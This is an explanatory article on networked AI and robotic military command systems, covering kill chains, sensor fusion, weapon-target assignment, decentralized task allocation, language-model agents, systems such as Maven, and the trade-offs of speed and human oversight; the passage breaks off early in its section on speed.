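# Networks of AI and robots as military command systems: speed, brittleness and human oversight

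## Command, staffs and cyber-physical systems

A military command system is the arrangement of people, procedures, equipment and communications through which a commander directs armed forces. For most of military history, people did nearly all of the work, with officers collecting reports, drawing up plans and passing on orders. Machines now do a growing share of this work, as armed forces connect sensors such as radars and drones to AI software, and that software to weapons and robots. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) launched a programme called Agent Network. It uses AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own tools and sources. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military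 Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026).

### Commanders and their staffs

Command is distinct from control, although soldiers usually say the two words together. Command is the authority to set aims and direct forces, with responsibility for the result. *Mission Command* (2019), a U.S. Army doctrine manual, describes command as personal, meaning that only an individual can command, not a headquarters. Commanders may delegate authority to a subordinate, but they still answer to their own superior for what the subordinate does with it.

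Control means monitoring and adjusting what forces do as events unfold. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) treats it as feedback, in which reports show the commander the gap between the goal and the actual situation, and the commander adjusts the orders. Richard and colleagues define control similarly and point out that such a definition leaves open who or what performs each function. This lets an observer record that software has taken over part of control without first deciding whether anyone should have allowed it.

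Machines have long handled some kinds of control. The Marine Corps manual gives the example of a guided missile in flight, which needs corrections so quick and precise that only a computer can make them. The manual reserves tactics and strategy, at the other extreme, for experienced people. The dispute about AI concerns the many tasks in between, most of which are staff work.

A staff is the group of officers who gather information, draft plans and pass orders for a commander. Western staffs usually have one section that studies the enemy, another that runs current operations, and others that handle supply, communications and personnel. Staff officers work in the commander's name and do not themselves command the fighting units.

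The Marine Corps manual opens with a short story. At 11.18, in driving rain, two attack helicopters come across an enemy armoured column of at least battalion strength in an area that headquarters had marked as impassable and so hardly watched. The pilots would normally report to the air support centre, but the cloud keeps them too low for a clear radio link, and their airfield is nearly half an hour away. Even if a report reached the centre, it would still have to be believed and passed to the units in danger. So one pilot lands next to a friendly vehicle, and at 11.32 he is tracing the column's route on a captain's map.

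The two captains agree on a response almost at once, but the division above them, a formation of many thousands, needs hours. At 14.55 its general finishes a half-hour briefing to his staff on the new situation, and his operations officer lists what has to change: where intelligence units look, what the artillery covers, how supplies reach units that are heading a different way, which troops form the new reserve, and all of the air support. Each change is simple enough, but together they take time because they depend on one another. For example, nobody can finish the artillery plan before knowing where the infantry will be.

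Command work includes checking as well as collecting and coordinating. In a scene shortly before the general's briefing, a lieutenant reports enemy troops on his flank, while a friendly company that should be near there is missing from the captain's electronic map. Either that company is badly lost or somebody has entered the wrong code into its radios. The captain sends his most experienced sergeant to look, which takes time but may well prevent one Marine company from firing on another. The last step is approval, when the chief of staff reads a two-page order, initials it and sends it out.

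Armies met the growth of information by adding people. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace the process to the years between the world wars, when general staffs became more elaborate to keep up with battles that were faster and more spread out. Staffs have since added sections for air, space and information operations. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), whose author worked with researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the outcome as diminishing returns and a "coordination nightmare". Ten sections that all consult each other form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Real staffs do not consult in every pair, but the work of coordination still tends to rise faster than the headcount.

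### The kill chain and Boyd's loop

Two models describe how a force gets from a sighting to an action. The first, the kill chain, is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. US forces commonly list six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They apply to the column in the rain as follows.

- Find: the helicopter crew notices vehicles on a muddy track and recognises them as enemy types.
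- Fix: the pilot marks their position on the captain's map.
- Track: he traces their direction of travel, towards a town at a crossroads.
- Target: the captains choose the means. The pilot has fuel for perhaps one pass, and they decide to wait, keep the surprise and come back with more aircraft.
- Engage: the air commander plans to have her aircraft over the area by 15.00.
- Assess: people check what the attack did. By that night many of the red enemy symbols on the general's screen stand for units that can no longer fight, and he knows this because he has been forward to see.

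Latency is the time from detection to action, including every step in between. Here it was nearly four hours. A faster staff would have saved only some of that time, because the aircraft were also waiting for the weather to clear.

Unlike the kill chain, which follows a target, the second model follows a decision-maker. It comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. In the version the US Marine Corps teaches, a person observes the enemy, the surroundings and their own side, orients by working out what the information means, decides, and then acts. The results of the action become new observations, and the loop starts again. Boyd held that the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage, because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

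Orientation is the step outsiders most often overlook. When the captain hears about the column, he sees that his original mission is now pointless but that the larger aim of finding and destroying the main enemy force still stands. He also remembers a map exercise from the year before, in which he and the pilot turned a whole regiment to attack an enemy's flank. That memory influences his decision to turn the battalion ninety degrees to the left as much as the sighting does, and another officer with the same facts might have dug in instead.

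Boyd's loop is limited as a description of an army because, as Richard and colleagues observe, it follows one decision-maker. It leaves out the limits on what each person may authorise, communication between higher and lower headquarters, and who holds which information. NATO's cycle of collecting, deciding and effecting, with a connecting function in the middle, leaves out the same things. These omissions matter in the Marine Corps story, where each officer thinks quickly but delay builds up between them.

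Richard and colleagues borrow a scheme from the command theorists David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who compare ways of commanding by asking who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. An AI agent changes all three, often without anyone in the organisation having decided that it should. For example, an agent that chooses which databases and sensors to query has been given no authority over the battle, but its choices determine what information the commander has to reason from. An intelligence section under a named officer used to make those choices.

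### Cyber-physical systems

Engineers call machinery of this sort a cyber-physical system. It consists of computers and physical machines joined by feedback, so that software acts on the world and the sensed result returns to the software. A car's cruise control is a small example. It measures the speed, adjusts the throttle and measures again. Trevino's *Cyber Physical Systems* credits Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation with coining the term in about 2006.

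A cyber-physical system works in a closed loop, using sensor data to drive a physical process and then sensing the result. This separates it from most of the Internet of Things, the network-connected devices used in homes and industry. A doorbell camera, for example, mainly sends pictures to a telephone. Trevino, of the security company Fortinet, also calls the spread of cyber-physical systems a "technological singularity", a claim that goes far beyond the definition.

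A force of linked sensors, software and robots fits the definition closely. Suppose a radar picks up an approaching drone. Software combines the radar's readings into a track, a running estimate of where the object is and how it moves. The software then assigns an effector, meaning anything that acts on a target, such as an interceptor or a jammer. After an interceptor launches, the radar registers whether the drone keeps coming, and the software either ends the engagement or tries again. If an officer has to press a button before the launch, the loop still exists but includes a person. Marine doctrine already describes people as working parts of the command system and "not merely users of it".

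Unlike an error in a report, an error in a cyber-physical system can affect the data the system receives next. If the software mistakes a flock of birds for a drone and sends an interceptor, it uses up the interceptor and may turn a sensor away from the real threat. Delay also causes errors, because a moving target's recorded position is out of date within a few seconds.

### Weapons, advice and networks

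Public debate about military AI tends to confuse three kinds of system: autonomous weapons, decision-support tools and networked command systems. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support tool only advises. Richard and colleagues describe one that tracks the readiness of units across a theatre of war and proposes new assignments to the commander, who can ignore them. The Maven Smart System, which US headquarters use to sift sensor data for targets, is another. A networked command system connects many sensors, programs and effectors, and may include both decision-support tools and autonomous weapons.

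The network should be treated separately because it can behave in ways that none of its parts does alone. For example, one program might rank possible targets, another pair each target with the nearest suitable weapon, and a third send out the tasks. No single program both selects and attacks a target. But if the officers working between these programs approve whatever they receive, the chain as a whole comes close to doing both, and a rule written for autonomous weapons might never apply to it.

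Three related terms describe how much control a person has over a machine. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whose definitions Simonetti and Tripodi quote, uses "human in the loop" for a machine that performs a function and then stops until a person gives it input, so in practice someone must approve each action. With a "human on the loop", the machine carries on unaided while a person watches and can step in. With a "human out of the loop", nobody can intervene.

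These labels apply to functions, and one network can have functions of all three kinds at once. An officer may have to approve every strike on a building, only supervise the defence against incoming missiles, and have no influence over an interceptor in its last second of flight. The statement that a system "keeps a human in the loop" is therefore of little use unless it names the function. The label also guarantees little about how well the human can oversee the system. Richard and colleagues warn that oversight cannot be inferred from an operator's presence, because an opaque system that keeps changing becomes gradually harder for the operator to predict.

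### From SAGE to Joint All-Domain Command and Control

The first large cyber-physical command system, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), predates the term. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it in the 1950s to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to very large computers, which turned them into tracks on screens. Operators selected a track with a light-sensitive pointer and assigned a fighter to it. The computer calculated the fighter's course and could send steering signals to its autopilot. The first centre entered service in 1958. SAGE already had sensors, software and effectors, with human operators in between, but it dealt with one kind of target and one fairly predictable direction of attack.

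The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University conceived what became the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability in the early 1970s and tested a prototype at sea in 1990. It became a Navy programme in 1992. The system merges raw radar data from many ships and aircraft into one set of tracks accurate enough to fire on, so a ship can launch a missile at a target that its own radar has never detected. This clearly helps against low-flying cruise missiles beyond the horizon, but it also makes each ship depend on data that it cannot check with its own sensors.

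In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka made the idea into a general theory, network-centric warfare. They argued that power lay less in individual ships and aircraft than in the connections among them. Shared information would give all units the same picture of the situation, so they could coordinate without waiting for instructions. US forces bought more bandwidth. Lieutenant General Harry Raduege, who ran the Pentagon's communications agency, put it at 100 megabits per second in the Gulf War of 1991 and more than 3,000 in the Iraq war of 2003.

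The effect on command was partly the opposite of what the theory promised. Western armies profess mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates an aim and limits and leaves the method to them. A shared picture allows that, but it also lets a distant general follow every platoon, and Simonetti and Tripodi fear that the commander will turn from a coach into a chess player. They cite Afghanistan, where the theatre commander often held the authority to approve targets for squad and platoon operations. The Marine Corps story gives a milder example, in which a battalion commander, pleased with his detailed digital map, orders a platoon up a small valley that looks like a perfect approach. The lieutenant there faces a wall of thorns, and her troops have already found a better route less than 200 yards ahead.

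Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the current US concept, extends the network to every service and adds AI to sort incoming data. In its first demonstration, in Florida in December 2019, Air Force and Navy aircraft, a destroyer, an Army radar, an artillery unit and commercial sensors on the ground and in space shared data on simulated cruise missiles. Despite the name, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each run their own programme, and in July 2022 the Army's head of acquisition, Doug Bush, was still calling for a large joint office that could reconcile them.

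### Two claims to test

Advocates of more automation argue mainly from speed. According to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the staff model inherited from Napoleon's time is too slow for modern war, and AI now compresses decisions "from days to minutes". Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, likewise sees an unprecedented chance to speed up operations, with software that drafts several courses of action (alternative plans for one mission) and reduces the staff's mental load. Both predictions are plausible for the parts of staff work that consist of reading, sorting and drafting. They are less plausible when a decision has to wait for someone to check a doubtful report on the ground or for the rain to stop. The "days to minutes" claim is also hard to assess without a specific task and a measure of how long a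 human staff takes to do it.

CSIS also argues that large central headquarters are a poor place to concentrate decision-making, because China plans to disrupt American decision networks with cyber attacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes. This is a fair argument against large headquarters, but it applies equally to any force that relies on its data links.

The opposing claim is that these networks are brittle, that an enemy can deceive them, and that people cannot properly oversee them. A brittle system performs well under the conditions its builders expected, but its performance drops sharply outside them. Part of the evidence comes from Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented practices for testing military AI. They concluded that the usual methods rest on assumptions that AI agents weaken, such as the assumption that the system in the field is still the one that passed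 the test. They acknowledge that they relied on public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and ran no experiments. They also connect this claim to the one about speed, arguing that when agents hand work to other agents, activity speeds up and less time remains before a failure affects the picture the commander uses to make decisions.

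## How a sensor-to-effector network turns a detection into an action

The speed and brittleness of a networked command system, or sensor-to-effector network, both depend on the steps between the sensor and the weapon. Staffs used to carry out most of these steps by hand. For artillery, they were collecting the data, processing it, seeking permission, matching munitions and granting permission, according to a think-tank report quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Software can now do or prepare all of these steps, though armed forces generally say that they leave granting permission to people.

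In a hypothetical air-defence case, two cruise missiles are flying low over the sea towards a port. A warship offshore and a battery on a hill above the town each have a radar and one interceptor left, and an inland headquarters connects them.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Kind of software | Where a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar echoes, pictures | Points that are probably objects | Signal processing, image recognition | Sets the sensitivity, discards false detections |
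| Tracking | Points over time | One track per object | Statistical filter | Starts or deletes a track |
| Fusion | Tracks from several sensors | One combined track per object | Association and weighted averaging | Separates objects that the software merged |
| Identification | Tracks, transponder replies, flight plans | A label with a probability | Rules and classifiers | Changes the label, asks for another look |
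| Priority | Hostile tracks, list of places to defend | Ranked threats | Scoring rules | Sets the values beforehand, changes the ranking |
| Matching | Ranked threats, ready effectors | A proposed pairing | Optimisation | Picks another pairing or holds fire |
| Checks | The pairing, friendly positions, protected sites | A pass, a warning or a block | Map geometry and rules | Corrects the map, reviews warnings |
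| Approval | The proposal and its grounds | An order, a refusal or a delay | Display and messaging | Approves, or watches and can veto |
| Execution | The order | Launch and guidance | Control software | Aborts, if the weapon allows it |
| Assessment and retasking | New sensor data | Hit, miss or unclear, and a next task | The same trackers and optimiser | Judges unclear results, stops a second launch |

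### From echoes to a track

A radar receives echoes from waves, birds and rain as well as from missiles, so its software reports only echoes above a threshold. A high threshold can hide a small missile until it is close, but if the crew lowers the threshold to detect the missile sooner, the screen may fill with false detections.

The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how one US Army corps uses image recognition. After a satellite pass, algorithms search the images for objects such as missile launch vehicles, towed guns, radars and ships, and the whole staff sees the detections as a live layer on a map. Some detections become targets, while others confirm or rule out a suspicion about enemy activity or help the staff choose which areas to watch.

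Detections become useful for air defence only when software links them over time. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers a kilometre between two radar sweeps four seconds apart. The tracking software predicts where each object should be at the next sweep, looks for a new reading near that point and corrects its estimate. The standard method, the Kalman filter, weights the prediction and the new reading according to how uncertain each is.

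Sensor fusion combines several sensors' readings of the same object. Suppose the ship's radar puts missile 1 at 20.0 kilometres from the port with a typical error of 100 metres, while the hill radar puts it at 20.2 kilometres with a typical error of 50 metres. The usual formula weights each reading by one over the square of its error, so the hill radar counts four times as much. The combined estimate is 20.16 kilometres with a typical error of about 45 metres, slightly smaller than the hill radar's. The 45-metre figure is correct only if the two radars' errors are independent. If both radars take their own position from the same faulty navigation signal, their readings shift together, and the formula still gives 45 metres, which understates the error.

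Before the software can average readings in fusion, it has to work out which ones come from the same object, which is harder. If the ship reports two objects 300 metres apart and the hill radar reports one, there may be two missiles or three, and a wrong answer wastes an interceptor or lets a missile through.

Cruise, Blasch and colleagues (2019) base the robot swarm design in *Cyber-Physical Command-Guided Swarm* on the idea behind the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, whose fused tracks are accurate enough to fire on. The accuracy a track needs depends on the effector. In *Potential advantages of cognitive sensor-to-effector loops (CStELs)*, the Canadian defence scientist Labbé (2018) notes that an interceptor missile's homing characteristics set the minimum track quality for a valid engagement. A laser reaches its target almost at once but needs time to settle its narrow beam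 on it, and a jammer does not have to lock on.

### From a track to a ranked threat

The tracks show where the two objects are, but not what they are. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query, and most civil aircraft identify themselves too. A missile gives no reply. Suppose there are 100 tracks, 5 of them hostile, and that one friendly or civil aircraft in twenty also fails to reply because its equipment is broken or off. About 5 of the other 95 tracks will then be silent along with the 5 hostile ones, so a track that doesn't reply is about as likely to be friendly or civil as hostile.

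Software therefore adds other evidence, such as speed, height, direction of approach and flight plans, and gives each track a label with a probability. An operator can change the label, telephone air traffic control or send an aircraft to look. The operator may not have time for much of this, because a missile detected 60 kilometres away and travelling at the speed given above arrives in four minutes.

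To rank the threats, the software combines each missile's predicted path with a list of the places that matter most, which commanders usually draw up before the fighting. In this case, missile 1 is heading for a fuel depot next to housing and gets a value of 10, while missile 2 is heading for a warehouse and gets 6. These values come from a commander's judgement about which losses would harm the port most.

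### Matching effectors to targets

Choosing which effector to use against which target is the weapon-target assignment problem, which operations researchers have studied since the 1950s. Its usual form is:

minimise Σj Vj Πi (1 − pij)^xij

Here Vj is the value that missile j threatens, and pij is the probability that interceptor i destroys missile j. The variable xij is 1 if interceptor i goes to missile j and 0 otherwise, and each interceptor can go to at most one missile. The product is the chance that missile j survives everything fired at it. Multiplying that chance by Vj and summing over all missiles gives the expected loss.

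The ship's interceptor (number 1) has a 0.8 chance of stopping missile 1 and a 0.5 chance of stopping missile 2. The hill battery's interceptor (number 2) has a 0.7 chance of stopping missile 1 and a 0.2 chance of stopping missile 2. If both fire at once, they can be assigned to the missiles in four ways.

| Ship's interceptor goes to | Hill's interceptor goes to | Expected loss from missile 1 | Expected loss from missile 2 | Total |
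|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile 1 | Missile 2 | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Missile 1 | Missile 1 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Missile 2 | Missile 1 | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Missile 2 | Missile 2 | 10.0 | 6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 12.4 |

If each crew chose its own target, both would fire at missile 1. The ship's interceptor prevents an expected loss of 8 against missile 1 and 3 against missile 2, while the hill's prevents 7 and 1.2. With both interceptors fired at missile 1, the total expected loss is 6.6. If a rule forbids firing both at the same missile and the ship keeps missile 1, the loss rises to 6.8. The best plan sends the ship's interceptor to missile 2, which it is less likely to hit, because the hill battery can do almost nothing about that missile. Neither crew would find this plan by looking only at its own odds, which is the basic case for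 letting a network assign interceptors to missiles.

The plan is sensitive to its inputs, however. If the commander had valued the fuel depot at 13 instead of 10, sending both interceptors to missile 1 and none to missile 2 would give the lowest expected loss. That plan would also be best if the ship's true chance of stopping missile 2 were below 0.4 instead of 0.5. Such probabilities come from trials and simulations, and an enemy may well have changed its missiles since. An officer who sees only the recommended pairing cannot tell how close the decision was.

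The number of possible assignments also grows quickly. Two interceptors, each of which can go to either of two missiles or stay in its launcher, give nine combinations. Twenty interceptors against twenty missiles give more than 10^26. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, so working systems use approximations that usually come close. The US Air Force has run a design event at Nellis, near Las Vegas, to build small AI programs that help operators with this step. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader* (2025) calls this step the "match effectors" function.

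### Checks, approval and a second look

Before anyone launches, the software checks the pairing against what else is in the area. It looks for friendly aircraft in the interceptor's path and places where debris would fall on people or, in a strike on land, for hospitals and other protected sites near the target. The Maven Smart System shows possible targets in yellow boxes and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue outlines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. These checks depend on the map being right. In the Marine Corps story of the armoured column, a friendly company was missing from the captain's electronic map, so software checking a strike against that map would have given no warning.

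A single approval can cover more than one question. In 2020, soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps in North Carolina tried out a program that scanned satellite pictures for targets. It picked out a disused tank and asked them to confirm the choice. Once they had agreed, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The soldiers confirmed that the program had recognised a tank. Whether anybody should fire at it, with that weapon and at that moment, is a separate question, and one button can easily cover both. At the port, the officer has to judge the labels on two tracks and the pairing within the four minutes.

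After a launch, the sensors that found the missiles also show whether the interceptors worked. Labbé cites a US Naval Postgraduate School simulation of cruise missiles attacking ships. Some missiles got through under every design, but the study's proposed design did significantly better than the Navy's existing one. The study recommended a re-engagement loop, which allows a second attempt after a miss, and keeping a person in the decision. Labbé, writing about a decade later, suggests that supervised AI could replace a full-time human in that decision.

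In the port example, the expected loss falls if there is time to fire one interceptor and see the result before firing the other. The hill battery fires at missile 1, with a 0.7 chance of hitting it. If it hits, the ship fires at missile 2 and the expected loss is 3. If it misses, the ship fires at missile 1 and the expected loss is 8. The average is 4.5, a quarter less than the 6.0 of the best simultaneous plan. To get this benefit, the network has to leave enough time between shots and judge hits correctly. If it mistakes falling debris for a surviving missile, the ship's interceptor goes to the wrong place.

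### Dividing the work without a centre

If an attack destroys or cuts off the headquarters that matches launchers to targets, the launchers can still divide the targets among themselves by exchanging messages, for example by holding an auction. Each launcher calculates how much it would contribute against each target and sends that figure as a bid.

Under the simplest rule, the highest bid wins. The ship bids 8 for missile 1 and the hill bids 7, so the ship takes missile 1 and the hill takes missile 2. This is the plan with an expected loss of 6.8, slightly worse than if the crews had not coordinated.

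Adding prices solves the problem. In the auction method that the mathematician Dimitri Bertsekas proposed in 1979, bidding on a target raises its price until one bidder would gain more from another target. The ship's interceptor is worth 8 against missile 1 and 3 against missile 2, so the ship can bid up to 5 for missile 1 before missile 2 becomes the better choice. The hill battery's interceptor is worth 5.8 more against missile 1 than against missile 2, so the hill can bid higher. It wins missile 1 at a price just above 5, and the ship takes missile 2. This is the best plan, with an expected loss of 6.0, and neither battery needed the other's full data to reach it. This version allows only one interceptor per missile, so it cannot find plans in which assigning two to the same missile is better.

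Consensus methods assign tasks without the central machine that an auction may still need to collect the bids. Every machine keeps a list of the highest bid it has received for each task and passes the list to its neighbours. A machine that receives a higher bid than its own gives up the task and bids for another. Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published a well-known version in 2009 and proved that, under certain conditions, its result is at least half as good as the best possible one. But the lists take time to spread, and a broken link can split the group in two. Each half then settles on its own winner, and two machines may go after the same target.

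To divide a mission into tasks that machines can bid for, Cruise and colleagues propose hierarchical task network planning, in which software breaks a broad instruction into smaller ones until it reaches signals to motors. For example, "search the bay" could become three sectors to cover, then a route through each sector, and finally rudder and throttle commands for each boat. Boats can search separate sectors at the same time, but a boat asked to inspect a contact must wait until another has found one. In this design, a single operator supervises the swarm, setting its objectives and correcting it during the mission.

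### What language-model agents add

None of the steps above needs a language model. Trackers and optimisers work on numbers, and most are older than modern AI. But staffs also receive a lot of text. Defence officials say that Maven processes about 6 million pages a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

A language model can turn some of this text into data the rest of the chain can use. Suppose a fishing boat near the port radios that two fast objects have just passed low overhead, heading east. An agent could extract the time, place and direction, search the track database for a match, rerun the assignment optimiser with the new information, and draft a message for the duty officer. It should let the optimiser choose the pairings, because a language model can produce one that sounds plausible but is wrong.

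Richard and colleagues separate the model, which interprets its input and chooses actions, from the agent, which is the model together with its memory, its tools and the program that runs it in a loop. The deployed system also includes other agents, the operators and their organisation. In an agent, the output of each step becomes the input of the next. If ten steps each have a 95 per cent chance of being right, and nobody catches the errors, the whole sequence has about a 60 per cent chance of being right. In practice errors are not independent and people catch some, but the figure shows why a good result on single answers does not mean a good result on a long task.

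Agents can also direct machines. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes Fury, a Scout AI product in which one program assigns tasks to each ground vehicle and drone in ordinary language. When a drone finds the target vehicle, Fury sends other machines to support the drone, changes their tasks and later assesses the damage. It also enforces fleet-wide limits, such as timing and who may authorise what, while a person supervises. These functions cover most of the steps in the table, but the account describes what the product is meant to do and gives no failure rate.

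The Pentagon's Agent Network mainly does staff work. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and leaves every decision to commanders. The project builds on software from Palantir, the company behind Maven, and from Lumbra, a smaller firm whose programs coordinate AI agents. Its sponsor, the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026), describes a wider scope on its CDAO website, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The two descriptions are compatible if the agents prepare each step and people authorise it, although an agent that reduces a hundred tracks to three options has already made most of the selection.

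### Central, hierarchical and distributed designs

Designers must also choose where the software runs. In a central design, all the data goes to one place, which sends back orders. A hierarchical design has local centres that handle nearby events and pass summaries upwards, much as battalions report to a division. In a distributed design, the machines share data with their neighbours and divide tasks among themselves.

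| Design | Delay | Bandwidth | Dependence on one node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | A round trip to the centre for every decision | High if sensors send raw data | Total, unless there is a backup |
| Hierarchical | Short for local decisions, longer for those that cross a boundary | Moderate, because local centres send summaries | Losing a local centre disables or isolates its group |
| Distributed | Short between neighbours, longer when the whole group must agree | Low for tracks and bids, but messages multiply as the group grows | Low for any single machine, though a broken link can split the group |

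Bandwidth often determines where sensor data is processed. If 100 drones each send video at 5 megabits per second, the centre must receive 500 megabits per second, which is hard to sustain by radio even without jamming. If each drone processes its own video and sends only tracks, at perhaps a thousand bits per second, the total falls to 0.1 megabits per second, but the centre can no longer check the video itself. Labbé adds that the channel that manages the network must be dependable even though it carries little data, while two radars exchanging raw signals need a fast link but can tolerate gaps.

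Central designs are better at seeing the whole situation, as the example of the two interceptors showed. Labbé proposes combining local processing, which gives users quick results and avoids a single point of failure, with a centre that supplies the wider context. In *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, Kott and Stump (2019) of the US Army Research Laboratory put more weight on broken communications. Jamming and the need for radio silence will often cut machines off, so Kott and Stump conclude that a central team cannot defend all of them against malware and that each machine needs its own defensive software. They also suspect that human attention will run short before bandwidth does, which is a reason to send people less information whatever the design.

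Cruise and colleagues sketch three possible architectures for a swarm but do not choose between them. They leave open how a fault would spread through each and why the designs would perform differently. The best choice probably depends on the function. A port's air defence has minutes to respond, good cables and a fixed place to protect, which all favour a centralised design, whereas drones over a jammed front line have none of these.

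### Systems in use and under test

The Maven Smart System covers most of the chain from detection to action. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. Tom's Hardware reports that in Palantir's public demonstrations, the system takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. It detects and classifies objects, and a recommender then proposes which weapon and munition to use on each target. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, adds that users can also follow the outcome in the same program, and that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems by the Pentagon AI chief's count.

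The XVIII Airborne Corps did much to develop a working sensor-to-effector chain through Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that began in 2020. MeriTalk (2024) reports that John Cogbill, one of the corps' generals, told a conference that the original aim was to take in data, run AI on it to find possible targets, and pass those targets digitally to a shooter.

Maven has since spread well beyond artillery staffs. A senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves. Previously, only named commands had access, and only on the secret network. In November, Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes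 Maven Smart System* that the Coast Guard's plans also include Maven.

The user figures include people who do not choose targets. Marines now file their routine situation reports through Maven, and other staff use it for logistics, readiness and budget data. Mazol gives 50,000 users for January, but a later Tom's Hardware article gave "more than 20,000 active users", so the two counts may define users differently. The growth does show that many headquarters now depend on one platform. Mazol described secure computing power as one of the department's biggest challenges and wants some of it in containers near the front, which would make Maven less dependent on distant data centres.

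Next Generation Command and Control, the US Army's programme for its fighting divisions, puts sensor readings into a shared data layer open to every level of the division. Previously, units sent readings to a separate command centre that compared and combined them. Osborn (2026) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, an officer of the 4th Infantry Division, who says that the commander sees the rawest and most recent data and that the resulting decision returns to the tactical level through the same layer. Gateways translate between incompatible radio networks. One commercial gateway can show the positions of small drones on the same picture as crewed aircraft and lets command software send the drones their missions. Osborn's account relies on the programme's own officers and a manufacturer's essay. It gives the gain in speed as "minutes to seconds" in one sentence and as milliseconds in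 another, and cites no test for either figure.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is software for dividing tasks among many machines under one operator's instructions. At present, each drone needs at least one trained person to steer it through all but the simplest tasks (Breaking Defense, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US forces, opened a prize challenge for the orchestrator worth up to $100 million on 13 January 2026, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The software has to turn a commander's intent, expressed by voice, text or touch, into instructions that many kinds of vehicle can carry out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the Warfare Group's director, wants operators to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of through menus, and always to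 understand what the system is doing and why (DIU, 2026).

Orders in plain language are easy to give but also easy to misread. "Keep the northern channel clear until noon" could mean keeping enemy boats out or keeping one's own boats away, and the orchestration software has to choose one meaning or ask the operator. The operator will see a misreading in time only if the software shows its interpretation before the vehicles move.

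The competition runs in rounds of rising difficulty, and companies that fail a round drop out. In November 2026 the department said the work was moving ahead. Evaluators had tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could handle different vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. The department will publish the results only after the competition ends, so outsiders don't yet know how many vehicles one person managed or how often the software misinterpreted instructions. Commercial products already do part of the job. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* names Anduril's Lattice, which fuses sensor data and lets operators give autonomous machines broad tasks, though not mainly in plain language.

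Ukraine's Delta system developed during wartime from the work of volunteers in the drone group Aerorozvidka, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023. Soldiers open Delta on a laptop, tablet or phone to see a shared map that combines reports from drones, satellites, fixed sensors and people on the ground, and they can add their own observations. The government also allowed Delta to run on cloud servers outside Ukraine, where Russian missiles cannot easily reach them, although users then need a connection to those servers. Delta mainly helps with the early steps of the chain, since a unit that shares an accurate map can find and confirm a target without waiting for a higher headquarters. Matching and approval stay largely with the units.

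Much less is public about Chinese systems. The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on the Chinese military describes a concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. A network of sensors and command posts would use big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's operational system, and forces from several services would then strike them together. This closely resembles the American concept, but it is an ambition, and the description comes from a rival's assessment. Cruise and colleagues warned in 2019 that China might field a swarm under a single operator by 2025, a decade before the US Navy planned to. They offered this as a possibility to plan for and gave no evidence of such a programme. Chinese companies have since shown drone swarms at arms fairs and on state television. These displays can prove that the drones fly in formation, but they reveal little about how the drones share tracks,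 who approves an attack, or what happens when the links fail.

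## Speed: what is gained, and when it matters

Manufacturers and armed forces describe nearly all of these systems as fast, but the word covers three quantities that can change separately. Latency is the delay between detection and action in a single case. Throughput is the number of cases a system handles in a given time. Tempo compares one side's pace of deciding and acting with its opponent's, so measuring it requires figures from both sides.

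Suppose a targeting team takes 30 minutes per case and so handles two an hour. If the commander adds nine more teams, the headquarters handles twenty an hour, but each case still takes 30 minutes, so a truck that drives off after 20 minutes escapes. Software that cuts the time per case to three minutes also lets one team handle twenty an hour, and the truck might not escape. If the enemy installs similar software, both sides' latency falls, but the difference in tempo between them may not change.

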